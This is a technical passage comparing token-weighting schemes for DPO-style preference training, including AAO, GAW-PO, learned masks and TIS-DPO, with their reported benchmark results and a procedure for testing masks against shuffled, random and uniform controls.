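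The third case is meant to emphasise distinctive tokens, but a token that resembles nothing in the other response ($S=0$) gets a weight of 1, the same as in DPO. With a lower threshold of 0.3, no weight exceeds 1.3. AAO therefore works mainly by suppressing shared tokens.

In the flight example, "hours" has an exact match and gets a weight of 0, which is better than OTPO's result. But "two" and "five" are both number words and probably have similar embeddings, so they could lose weight too. Input embeddings also ignore context. Dutulescu and colleagues give an example in which a wrong number in the rejected response counts as shared because the same digit appears elsewhere in the chosen response, where it is correct.

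In long responses, most punctuation and common function words have an exact match somewhere in the other response, so AAO gives them weights near 0. The frequency mask of Saini and colleagues does much the same by counting words. Some of AAO's benefit may come just from down-weighting these tokens.

Li and colleagues report large gains from AAO. With a base version of Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate from DPO's 22.45 to 28.36 and the Arena-Hard score from 26.0 to 41.0. Models trained with random weights did worse than DPO on length-controlled AlpacaEval for all four starting models, so uneven weights alone do not explain the improvement.

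In AAO, a small network sets the two thresholds, and Li and colleagues add two losses to train it. One is the negative log-probability of the chosen response, the ordinary fine-tuning loss. If its gradient reaches the policy, AAO also fine-tunes the model on the chosen responses, which DPO does not do. The other loss is the average cosine similarity between the weighted embeddings of the two responses. Multiplying a vector by a positive number does not change its cosine similarity with another vector, so this loss, as printed, does not depend on the weights and cannot train the thresholds.

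Dutulescu and colleagues tested AAO with fixed thresholds of 0.6 and 0.3. AAO averaged 40.52 on 11 benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and programming, slightly below DPO's 41.02. Their model and benchmarks differed from those in the original AAO experiments, so this result does not refute the original result, but it gives no sign that the weights help by themselves.

OTPO and AAO treat the tokens shared by two responses in opposite ways, yet both report better results than DPO. Matching the responses can locate these tokens, but their importance depends on what the preference is about.

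### Comparing gradients

GAW-PO uses the label to estimate how penalising a rejected token would affect the chosen response. It does this with the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the model's parameters, which is the direction in which changing the parameters makes the token more probable.

Let $g_t$ be this gradient for a rejected token and $g^+$ the gradient for the chosen response. A small training step of size $\eta$ that makes the rejected token less probable moves the parameters by $-\eta g_t$. To a first approximation, the log-probability of the chosen response then changes by

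$$-\eta\,\langle g_t, g^+\rangle.$$

If the inner product is positive, penalising the token also makes the chosen response less probable, so the token should get a smaller weight. If the inner product is negative, the penalty makes the chosen response more probable.

GAW-PO computes this inner product for two versions of $g^+$, one from the chosen response in the same pair and one averaged over all chosen responses in the dataset. It takes the larger result as the score $s_t$ and sets

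$$w_t = \sigma\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'}|s_{t'}|}\right).$$

For example, dividing scores of 4, 0 and -2 by 4 gives 1, 0 and -0.5, and the weights are 0.27, 0.50 and 0.62. Tokens of the chosen response keep a weight of 1.

Before summing the gradients of the chosen tokens, Dutulescu and colleagues divide each by $2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability, so that a few low-probability tokens do not dominate the sum.

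The dataset-wide average uses information that no single pair contains, and it gave the larger inner product for about 21% of rejected tokens. However, it reflects everything chosen responses have in common, including ordinary grammar and formatting, and does not isolate what distinguishes them from rejected responses.

Unlike AAO's weights, these depend on context. In one example, a rejected answer classifies chemical compounds, and the word fragment "acid" gets a low weight where it is correct and a high weight where it is wrong. In another, correctly copied drug names get low weights, while the start of an invented drug combination gets a high one. These are three selected examples, but their weights are closer to what a mask should assign than any printed for MaPO.

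### A constant weight as a control

The sigmoid in GAW-PO receives a number between -1 and 1, so every weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73. No rejected token counts more than 2.7 times as much as another, and all of them count less than in DPO. One extreme score also pushes the other tokens' weights towards 0.5, as an outlier does in MaPO. If one score is 100 and the others lie between -5 and 5, the others get weights between 0.49 and 0.51.

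GAW-PO might therefore work mainly because it halves the penalty on rejected responses. DPO can widen the margin while both responses lose probability. With log-ratio sums of -1.6 for the chosen response and -2.0 for the rejected one, the difference is 0.4, but a constant weight of 0.489 on the rejected tokens turns it into

$$-1.6 - 0.489 \times (-2.0) = -0.62.$$

The loss now penalises this outcome, without any information about which tokens matter.

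Dutulescu and colleagues did run this control. They trained one model with a constant weight of 0.489 on every rejected token, the average of GAW-PO's weights, and another with random token weights between 0 and 1. GAW-PO averaged 47.82 across the benchmarks, the constant weight 45.73 and the random weights 44.46. Choosing the tokens by gradient therefore added about 2.1 points over the constant weight. More than half of that gain came from one programming benchmark, HumanEval+, where GAW-PO scored 75.35 and the constant weight 62.40. Without this benchmark, the average gain is 1.0 point.

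All three runs used a $\beta$ of 0.002, at which DPO lost nearly all of its performance. The constant weight prevented most of that loss, so much of GAW-PO's stability at low $\beta$ comes from the smaller penalty.

The main comparison, which used a $\beta$ of 0.1, has no such control. It started from the SFT version of OLMo 3 7B, an open model. GAW-PO averaged 41.99 on the 11 benchmarks, 0.97 points above DPO's 41.02. It was best on 8 benchmarks but scored 3.5 points below DPO on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

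Dutulescu and colleagues also used different learning rates for the two methods, $1\times10^{-5}$ for GAW-PO and $2\times10^{-6}$ for DPO, the latter following the OLMo developers' recipe. In a separate comparison with both methods at the higher rate, they performed similarly at larger values of $\beta$ and differed clearly only when $\beta$ was 0.01 or lower. The learning rate may therefore explain much of the 0.97-point gain. The results at a $\beta$ of 0.002 are better evidence for the method, because GAW-PO also beat the best DPO run at any $\beta$ in that comparison.

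Another gradient-based method, TI-DPO, combines a preset bell curve over token positions with only the size of a gradient, which measures how strongly the model's output depends on a token. It did slightly worse than DPO in the OLMo comparison, averaging 40.91. In tests by Huang and colleagues, it barely improved on the SFT model, raising length-controlled AlpacaEval from 9.20 to 9.94, while DPO reached 22.88. As with the judge's gradients in *Grad2Reward*, much of the useful information seems to be in the gradient's sign.

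### Training the mask on the preference loss

For the learned mask in *SparsePO*, Christopoulou and colleagues take the reference model's hidden vector $h^{(l)}_t$ at each layer $l$ and token $t$ and compute

$$m^{(l)}_t = \text{ReLU}\big(h^{(l)}_t\cdot w^{(l)} + b^{(l)}\big).$$

A second step combines the layers into one weight:

$$m_t = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l v_l\, m^{(l)}_t\Big).$$

Training adjusts $w^{(l)}$, $b^{(l)}$ and $v_l$ together with the policy. If two layers give 0.8 and -0.3 before the first ReLU, the ReLU turns them into 0.8 and 0, and with $v = (0.5, 1)$ the token's weight is 0.4. In GPT-2 Large, the mask has about 46,000 parameters, compared with the model's 774 million.

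The label affects these parameters only through the loss. Leaving out the KL terms, the derivative of the loss with respect to a token's weight is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-M)\,\rho_t \ \text{ (chosen)}, \qquad +\beta\,\sigma(-M)\,\rho_t \ \text{ (rejected)}.$$

If three tokens in the chosen response have log-ratios of 0.5, 0.1 and -0.2, the loss pushes the first token's weight up five times as strongly as the second's and pushes the third's down. The mask therefore favours tokens that the policy has already learned to change in the right direction. Because a larger weight also strengthens the push on the policy, early differences can grow. A decisive word that is hard for the policy to learn may lose its weight and receive even less training.

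This feedback isn't necessarily harmful. Rafailov and colleagues introduced errors into a job-offer summary, and a trained policy's log-ratios changed most at those errors. A mask that follows the log-ratios could therefore select the right tokens, but it would reinforce a spurious pattern in the same way.

At the start of training, every log-ratio and KL term is zero, so the mask gets no gradient. It can start learning only after the policy has changed, and the policy's first update uses whatever weights the untrained layers produce. The high share of zeros at the start of the film-review runs therefore probably reflects how the layers were initialised. Christopoulou and colleagues suggest instead that the mask first identifies the most informative words and later adds others.

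The formula allows the loss to fall without better token selection in two ways. The weights have no upper bound, so once the margin is positive, scaling them all up widens it, just as a larger $\beta$ would. The final ReLU can also set the weights of tokens whose log-ratios reduce the margin to 0. A token with a weight of 0 passes no gradient to the mask, so its weight can become positive again only if other tokens change the shared mask parameters.

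The mask applies the same parameters to chosen and rejected responses and takes only the reference model's vectors as input, so it cannot simply give high weights to one side. Even so, a falling loss is weak evidence that the mask has found relevant tokens.

### Probabilities from other models

A model that has already learned a preference can also supply token weights. TIS-DPO compares the probabilities that two models give to each token after the same preceding text. One model favours the preferred behaviour and the other favours the opposite. They can be the same model prompted in two ways, or two copies trained with DPO, one of them with the labels reversed. A large difference suggests that a token is relevant to the preference. A related method, cDPO, makes the same kind of comparison.

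SePO needs only one additional model, an "oracle" trained with DPO on part of the dataset. It selects tokens by comparing the oracle's token probabilities with the reference model's, then trains the policy on only those tokens. Selective-DPO (2025) selects tokens by the difference between the current policy and a reference model.

These weights are more closely connected to the preference than activations are, because they come from models trained on the labels. They also depend on how well that first round of training worked. If the oracle has learned that long answers are preferred, it will select the tokens that make answers long. In the comparison by Dutulescu and colleagues, TIS-DPO was the strongest competitor to GAW-PO, but its average of 41.34 was only 0.32 points above DPO's.

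Some methods use internal features in training in other ways. FPO, the sparse-autoencoder method of Yin and colleagues, penalises the policy for changing how active the autoencoder's features are, and does not identify the tokens a preference depends on. YFPO (2026) uses neurons to guide the reward.

### What each addition costs

MaPO needs no extra model pass. AAO adds little computation because it only looks up embeddings. In one test, it increased training time by 0.4% and added 62.5 megabytes of parameters. OTPO solves a matching problem for every pair, which takes little time compared with running the model.

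GAW-PO takes much more compute. Computing gradients for every token over all 7 billion parameters would be impractical, so Dutulescu and colleagues add a small set of parameters to the frozen model and compute gradients only for those. They avoid storing a gradient per token by using forward-mode differentiation, which gives the inner products of all rejected tokens' gradients with one chosen direction in a single pass. Computing the weights for about 209,000 pairs still took 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run. Developers do this once per dataset and can reuse the weights in later runs. Training two contrastive models for TIS-DPO on the same data would take roughly 80 GPU-hours if each needed a full run.

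| Method | Signal | Use of the label | Extra passes or training | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaPO | Average of the reference model's activations | None | None | No connection to the preference |
| AttentionPO | Attention from a verdict on both responses | None | Two forward passes per pair | No comparison with equal weights under the same settings |
| OTPO | Distances between last-layer vectors in the two responses | None | A matching step per pair | Favours shared tokens even when a difference decides |
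| AAO | Similarity of input embeddings in the two responses | Only in the extra losses | A small network for the thresholds | Ignores context |
| GAW-PO | Agreement between rejected-token and chosen-response gradients | Direct | About 1.5 training runs, once per dataset | Narrow range of weights; control at only one $\beta$ |
| Learned mask | Trained readout of the reference model's hidden vectors | Through the loss | Small layers trained with the policy | Can lower the loss without finding relevant tokens |
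| TIS-DPO | Token probabilities from two contrasting models | Through training or prompts | Two more models, or two prompts | Depends on how well the contrast captures the preference |
| SePO | Token probabilities from an oracle and the reference model | Through the oracle's training | One more training run on part of the data | Repeats the oracle's mistakes |

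## Testing a mask before relying on it

A developer can find many faults in a token mask before training by running the reference model once over a sample of the data. Finding out whether the mask helps requires training runs with suitable controls, which take much more compute. The steps below are ordered from least to most compute, so that a developer can drop a bad mask early.

### Inspecting the weights

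For a first look, it is enough to record the smallest and largest weight, the proportion of negative weights and the sum of the weights for each of a few hundred responses. With MaPO's printed formula, the sum should be zero up to rounding error. If it isn't, the code clips or rescales the weights, or its statistics include tokens from outside the response. A mask meant to replace DPO's equal weights should have no negative weights and a known average, preferably 1.

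For non-negative weights, the concentration is also worth recording:

$$N = \frac{\left(\sum_t m_t\right)^2}{\sum_t m_t^2}.$$

In a 200-token response, $N$ is 200 if all weights are equal and 1 if a single token has all the weight. A value close to 200 means training will hardly differ from DPO, and a value below about 5 means a handful of tokens will dominate training.

The next check is to sort the tokens into classes and divide each class's share of the weight by its share of the tokens. The classes could be the first token of the response, punctuation and line breaks, the 50 most frequent words, and the rest. If punctuation makes up 12% of the tokens and gets 30% of the weight, the ratio is 2.5, and the mask may reflect massive activations or attention sinks. Huang and colleagues found the excess attention on the first token by doing part of this check for AttentionPO.

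The developer can also check how much of the mask a simple rule could reproduce. One way is to compute each word's average weight over the sample, then replace every weight with its word's average. If the new mask has a correlation of 0.95 with the old one, the activations add little to a list of average word weights, and the developer could use the list instead. The same check works with averages by token position in the response.

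### Pairs that differ in a known span

Inspection can reveal a bad mask, but it can't show that a mask finds what a preference depends on. To test that, one can make a short span of a good response worse in one respect, then use the original as the chosen response and the altered copy as the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues planted errors in a summary in much the same way, but they examined a trained policy's log-ratios rather than a mask.

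Suppose that both responses have 200 tokens and differ in a span of 10. A mask unrelated to the difference gives that span 5% of the weight on average. If a mask gives the span 6%, each token in it gets 0.60% of the weight and each token outside it gets 0.49%, a ratio of about 1.2. If the mask gives the span 25%, each token in it gets 2.5% and each token outside it gets 0.39%, a ratio of 6.3.

How far chance alone can move the share depends on how uneven the weights are. Let $c$ be their standard deviation divided by their mean, $T$ the number of tokens and $k$ the number in the span. For $k$ tokens picked at random, the share has a standard deviation of

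$$\frac{k}{T}\cdot\frac{c}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{T-k}{T-1}}.$$

With $c = 1$, this is 1.5 percentage points, so chance could easily produce a 6% share in one pair but is very unlikely to produce 25%. AttentionPO's weights are much more uneven. For one of the models, $c$ is about 4.8, which gives 7.4 points, and with a mask like that even a 25% share in a single pair could be due to chance.

Averaging over many pairs removes most of the random variation. With $c = 1$ and 500 pairs, the uncertainty falls to 0.07 percentage points, so an average of 6% would be clearly above chance. A mask with that average would still be nearly useless, since 94% of its weight would fall on tokens that don't matter. A word list is a fairer standard than chance. If a list of frequent words removes half of the 200 tokens and none of the 10 that matter, the share of weight on those 10 rises to 10% without any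 activations. A mask that gives them 6% is worse than the list, while one that gives them 25% is clearly better.

The formula assumes that the weights of neighbouring tokens are unrelated, which is often wrong. A safer method is to slide a ten-token window along the same response and count how many positions have a larger share of the total weight than the known span. Shares are meaningless if the weights sum to zero, as MaPO's do in the printed version. In that case, one can instead compare each token in the span with each token outside it and count how often the token in the span has the larger weight, which would be 50% of the time by chance.

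A mask may give the altered words a high share only because it favours rare or surprising words. The altered words are usually numbers, names or adjectives, and an error is often an improbable word. A second set of pairs with decoy edits, which change words that don't matter to the preference, can check for this. In a test about sentiment, the real edit might turn "superb" into "dull" and the decoy might turn "Tuesday" into "Friday". If both spans get 25%, the mask doesn't distinguish what matters to the preference from other content words.

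### Datasets with marked sentences or spans

Planted errors are artificial, so the test is worth repeating on real responses whose faults have been marked. *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) built such a dataset to make models more factual. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated several answers to each of 8,046 questions, and an annotator model called ANAH-v2 marked every sentence as correct or incorrect. The answer with the highest proportion of correct sentences became the chosen response, and the answer with the lowest became the rejected response. The marks therefore show exactly what the preference depends on, although they include the annotator's mistakes.

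Some datasets also include human annotations of where a response goes wrong. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu et al., 2023), people marked faulty spans in long answers and also compared whole answers. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023), people labelled individual steps of mathematical solutions, and a developer could pair a correct solution with a faulty one to the same problem. For models that take images, people rewrote the false segments of image descriptions in *RLHF-V* (Yu et al., 2024), which yields pairs that differ mainly in those segments.

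In such data, chance is the proportion of tokens in marked sentences, which varies between responses, rather than 5%. The results for chosen and rejected responses also need to stay separate. Mask-DPO trains only on the correct sentences of the chosen response and the incorrect sentences of the rejected one. MaPO can't do this because it gives a response the same weights whether it is chosen or rejected. If it favoured incorrect sentences in both, it would score above chance on rejected responses and below chance on chosen ones, and a pooled average would hide both results.

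The marks can also be used as a mask, which gives a rough ceiling for what token weighting can achieve on the data. With this mask, Gu and colleagues reached a factuality score of 77.53, compared with 68.44 for plain DPO on the same pairs. ANAH-v2 produced both the marks and these scores, and the gain was smaller on FactScore, a separate evaluator, where the score rose from 23.43 to 25.56. Their ablation compares the mask only with plain DPO, so part of the gain could come from dropping sentences in general. A run that drops the same number of sentences at random would settle this. If a mask made from the marks doesn't beat plain DPO, an activation mask probably won't either.

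### Scrambling the model and the labels

Research on image classifiers offers two further checks. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested methods that highlight the pixels behind a classifier's decision. They replaced the classifier's trained parameters with random ones in one test and trained it on shuffled labels in another. A method that explains what the classifier has learned should produce a different picture after either change. The pictures from some popular methods changed little and resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no learning.

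The first test can be applied directly by recomputing the mask from a reference model with random parameters and comparing how the two masks rank the tokens. If the rankings are similar, the weights come from the words themselves, their positions or the architecture, not from anything the model learned. The label test doesn't need to be run for MaPO, which doesn't use the labels. For a learned mask, the test compares layers trained on shuffled labels with layers trained on the real ones. If both favour the same tokens, the mask did not learn to favour them from the preferences.

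These tests can only reject a mask, because a mask of random numbers, redrawn each time it is computed, would pass both. A failure does not necessarily mean the mask is bad either. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the outcome depends on the task as well as the method. This could happen with preference data, where a good mask may resemble one from a random model if the decisive words are also the rare ones. Binder and colleagues (2023) criticised randomising a network from the top layer down, because much of the signal from the lower layers survives, and found that common similarity measures favour noisy explanations. It is therefore better to randomise all layers and to try several sets of random parameters.

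In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker and colleagues (2019) used a more demanding test. They removed the pixels that a method ranked highest, retrained the classifier and measured how much accuracy it lost. Several widely used methods did no better than choosing pixels at random. Rong and colleagues (2022) objected that the shape of the removed area can reveal the class, so the retrained classifier may lose less accuracy than it should.

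In preference training, the equivalent is to train only on the tokens that the mask ranks lowest. The other tokens are left out of the loss but stay in the text as context, so there is no pattern of gaps for the model to learn from. Redundancy is a bigger concern, because the low-ranked tokens may contain much the same information about the preference. The model would then learn from them even if the mask had correctly picked out the most useful tokens.

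### Controls during training

If a mask passes the earlier checks, the next step is to train a model with it and compare that run with others that each differ from it in one respect. All the runs need the same data, code, starting model and amount of tuning.

| Control | What it shares with the mask | What an advantage over it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform weights | Total weight | The gain comes from a weaker or stronger push, or from the training settings |
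| Random weights | Total weight | Any uneven weights would have helped |
| Same weights, shuffled within each response | Every value, and so the total and the concentration | This particular spread of weights would have helped on any tokens |
| Same weights, shifted along the response | As above, and also runs of high weights | Weighting neighbouring tokens together would have helped anywhere |
| Average weight of each word | The typical weight of each word | A word list would have done as well |

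The shuffled mask is the most useful control. Random numbers between 0 and 1 are much more even than most real masks, so a concentrated mask can give different results from a random one regardless of which tokens it selects. Shuffling keeps the same weights and changes only which tokens receive them, so only that assignment can explain a difference. It also works for MaPO's printed formula, where the weights sum to zero and a uniform mask with the same total would therefore be zero everywhere and train nothing.

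For random and shuffled masks, the developer should draw the weights once per run and keep them fixed. If the developer redraws them each time the model sees a pair, every token's average weight over several epochs tends towards the same value, and the control becomes uniform weighting with added noise. Using a different draw for each seed reduces the risk that the result depends on one mask that happens to work well.

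Shuffling breaks up runs of high weights, so the table includes a shifted version. It moves the whole list of weights by a random number of positions, and weights that fall off the end return at the beginning. *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* (2026) addresses the same problem in ordinary fine-tuning with two random baselines that have the same number of tokens, one with scattered tokens and one with contiguous spans.

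### Matching the strength of training

The weights multiply $\beta$, so a mask with an average weight of 0.5 at a $\beta$ of 0.1 trains like one with an average of 1 at a $\beta$ of 0.05. Comparing the first mask with DPO at a $\beta$ of 0.1 therefore mixes the effect of weighting tokens differently with the effect of a lower effective $\beta$. *Commutator Memory* (2026) avoids a similar problem in a DPO experiment. Before comparing a set of supposedly harmful tokens with a random set, it checks that reweighting either set changes the total weight in the loss by the same amount.

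The usual remedy is to scale the weights in each response so that they average 1. All controls need the same scaling, because a difference in total weight between the two responses biases training by length, as *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* explains for DPO.

Equal totals still don't guarantee equal strength. Suppose that training can change each token's log-probability independently and equally easily. One step then changes the log-probability of token $t$ in proportion to $m_t$, and the loss multiplies that change by $m_t$ again when it computes the margin. The margin therefore grows in proportion to

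$$\sum_t m_t^2 = T(1 + c^2)$$

for weights with an average of 1. With $c = 1$, the margin at first grows twice as fast as with uniform weights. A shuffled mask has the same sum of squares, so it avoids this problem too.

For the other controls, comparing models' scores at equal KL divergence from the reference model is safer. This requires training each version at several values of $\beta$ and measuring the divergence on responses to the same prompts. The divergence must be unweighted, since a weighted version would leave out changes on tokens with low weights. *ConfPO* plots this comparison for two models, and training on selected tokens gives better results than training on all tokens at similar divergence.

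Testing at a single value of $\beta$ can overstate or understate a mask's advantage. When Dutulescu and colleagues compared GAW-PO with DPO, DPO did best at a $\beta$ of around 0.02 and nearly collapsed at 0.002. Testing only at 0.002 would have made GAW-PO's advantage look very large.

### The random mask in the *SparsePO* experiments

Christopoulou and colleagues ran one comparison of this kind in the October 2024 version of *SparsePO*. They trained Pythia-410M, a small model, with the learned mask, with random weights between 0 and 1, and with a binary version of the learned mask that turns every positive weight into 1 and all others into 0. The columns are those of the dialogue experiment:

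| Mask | Other five benchmarks | IFEval, instructions | IFEval, prompts | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 4.28 | 23.02 | 12.57 | 8.14 |
| Random | 4.54 | 20.26 | 9.61 | 7.51 |
| Binary | 4.37 | 18.71 | 8.50 | 7.01 |

The learned mask leads the random mask by 0.63 points, entirely because of IFEval. The random mask has the higher mean on the other five benchmarks and scores higher on four of them. The model trained with the learned mask solves 68 of IFEval's 541 prompts, compared with 52 for the random mask, a difference of about one and a half standard errors if the results are independent.

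Another of their ablations shows how little 0.63 points means. They varied only the weight decay on the mask's parameters, with these overall averages:

| Weight decay | 0 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 7.89 | 7.46 | 8.14 | 7.61 | 7.65 |

The learned mask's scores fall, rise and fall again as the weight decay increases, which looks more like chance than an effect of the setting. They range from 7.46 to 8.14, which includes the random mask's 7.51. The first table reports the best of these five runs, 8.14, but the random mask had a single run. The five runs average 7.75, only 0.24 points above the random mask.

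The binary mask scored below the random one, so training a binary mask did not help. No run used uniform weights, so it is unclear whether any of the three masks improved on unweighted training. The random weights averaged 0.5, but nothing forced the learned weights to have the same average, so the two runs may also have differed in overall weighting strength. These ablations did not include MaPO, so they provide no evidence that its weights beat random ones.

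### Random and selected tokens in other studies

Elsewhere, random selection has ranged from harmful to nearly harmless. ConfPO trains on the tokens to which the policy assigns below-average probability, about 40% to 49% of the total. *ConfPO* reports these length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, including a control that selects the same proportion of tokens at random:

| Starting model | All tokens (SimPO) | Random tokens | Selected tokens |
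|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.1 | 23.3 | 28.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 27.0 | 24.0 | 28.3 |

Dropping tokens at random lowered scores by 3 to 4 points, while selecting tokens by probability raised them 1.3 to 1.8 points above SimPO. The choice of tokens thus made a difference of 4.3 to 5.6 points, which a comparison with SimPO alone would have understated. In another experiment in the paper, the model trained only on high-probability tokens and learned to separate chosen from rejected responses accurately on them, but its answers did not improve. High training accuracy under a mask is therefore no evidence that the mask selects useful tokens.

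In reinforcement learning on mathematics, by contrast, training on a random subset of tokens worked almost as well as training on all of them. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on problems with answers that a program can check. Updating a random 20% of the tokens gave an accuracy of 42.60, compared with 43.55 for all tokens. In a second set of experiments the scores were 33.70 and 34.39, a gap about as large as the variation between runs. They divided the loss by the total weight, so dropping tokens did not weaken it. In a setting like this, matching full training while discarding 80% of the tokens does not show that a mask is better than a random one.

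They also selected tokens by how widely each one spreads its attention over the text. Training on the 20% with the most concentrated attention was stable but scored 31.72, below the random 20%, so a plausible selection rule can do worse than random selection. To test the effect of position, they trained on only the early or only the late part of each response. Training on the early part largely failed, and training on the late part did worse than training on all tokens, so position alone did not explain their results.

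*Beyond Entropy* (2026) includes the complement test, also in reinforcement learning. It selects the 10% of tokens at which the model's predictions differ most from the average of a group, and trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model either on those or on the other 90%:

| Tokens used | Solved in one attempt | Solved within four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| All | 57.45 | 78.45 |
| Selected 10% | 66.23 | 85.31 |
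| Other 90% | 60.62 | 85.08 |

On single attempts, training on the selected tokens did clearly better, but training on the rejected tokens also beat full training by 3 points. Within four attempts, training on the rejected tokens gave nearly the entire gain. Some of the benefit must therefore come from something other than finding the right tokens, which a comparison with full training alone would not have shown.

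### Seeds and the number of runs

The same attention study shows why a single run is not enough. When Li and colleagues trained only on the 20% of tokens with the most widely spread attention, five of eight runs collapsed into very short or incoherent answers. The other three averaged 35.80, better than full training, but the average over all eight was 22.10. A single run could have made the method look like either the new best or a complete failure, depending on the seed.

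Evaluating one trained model repeatedly doesn't measure the variation between training runs. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 0.71 points. The standard error falls to 0.41 with three runs of each version and to 0.25 with eight. Differences between token-weighting methods are typically half a point, so detecting one at two standard errors would take about eight runs of each version.

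Testing four versions at three values of $\beta$ with three seeds each takes 36 runs. Dutulescu and colleagues needed 40 GPU-hours to train a 7-billion-parameter model once, so at that rate the full comparison would take 1,440 GPU-hours. A developer can save most of that time by first comparing only the mask and its shuffled copy, at one $\beta$ with three seeds each, which takes six runs. If the scores overlap, any benefit from choosing these particular tokens is too small for six runs to detect, and the full comparison is probably not worth running.
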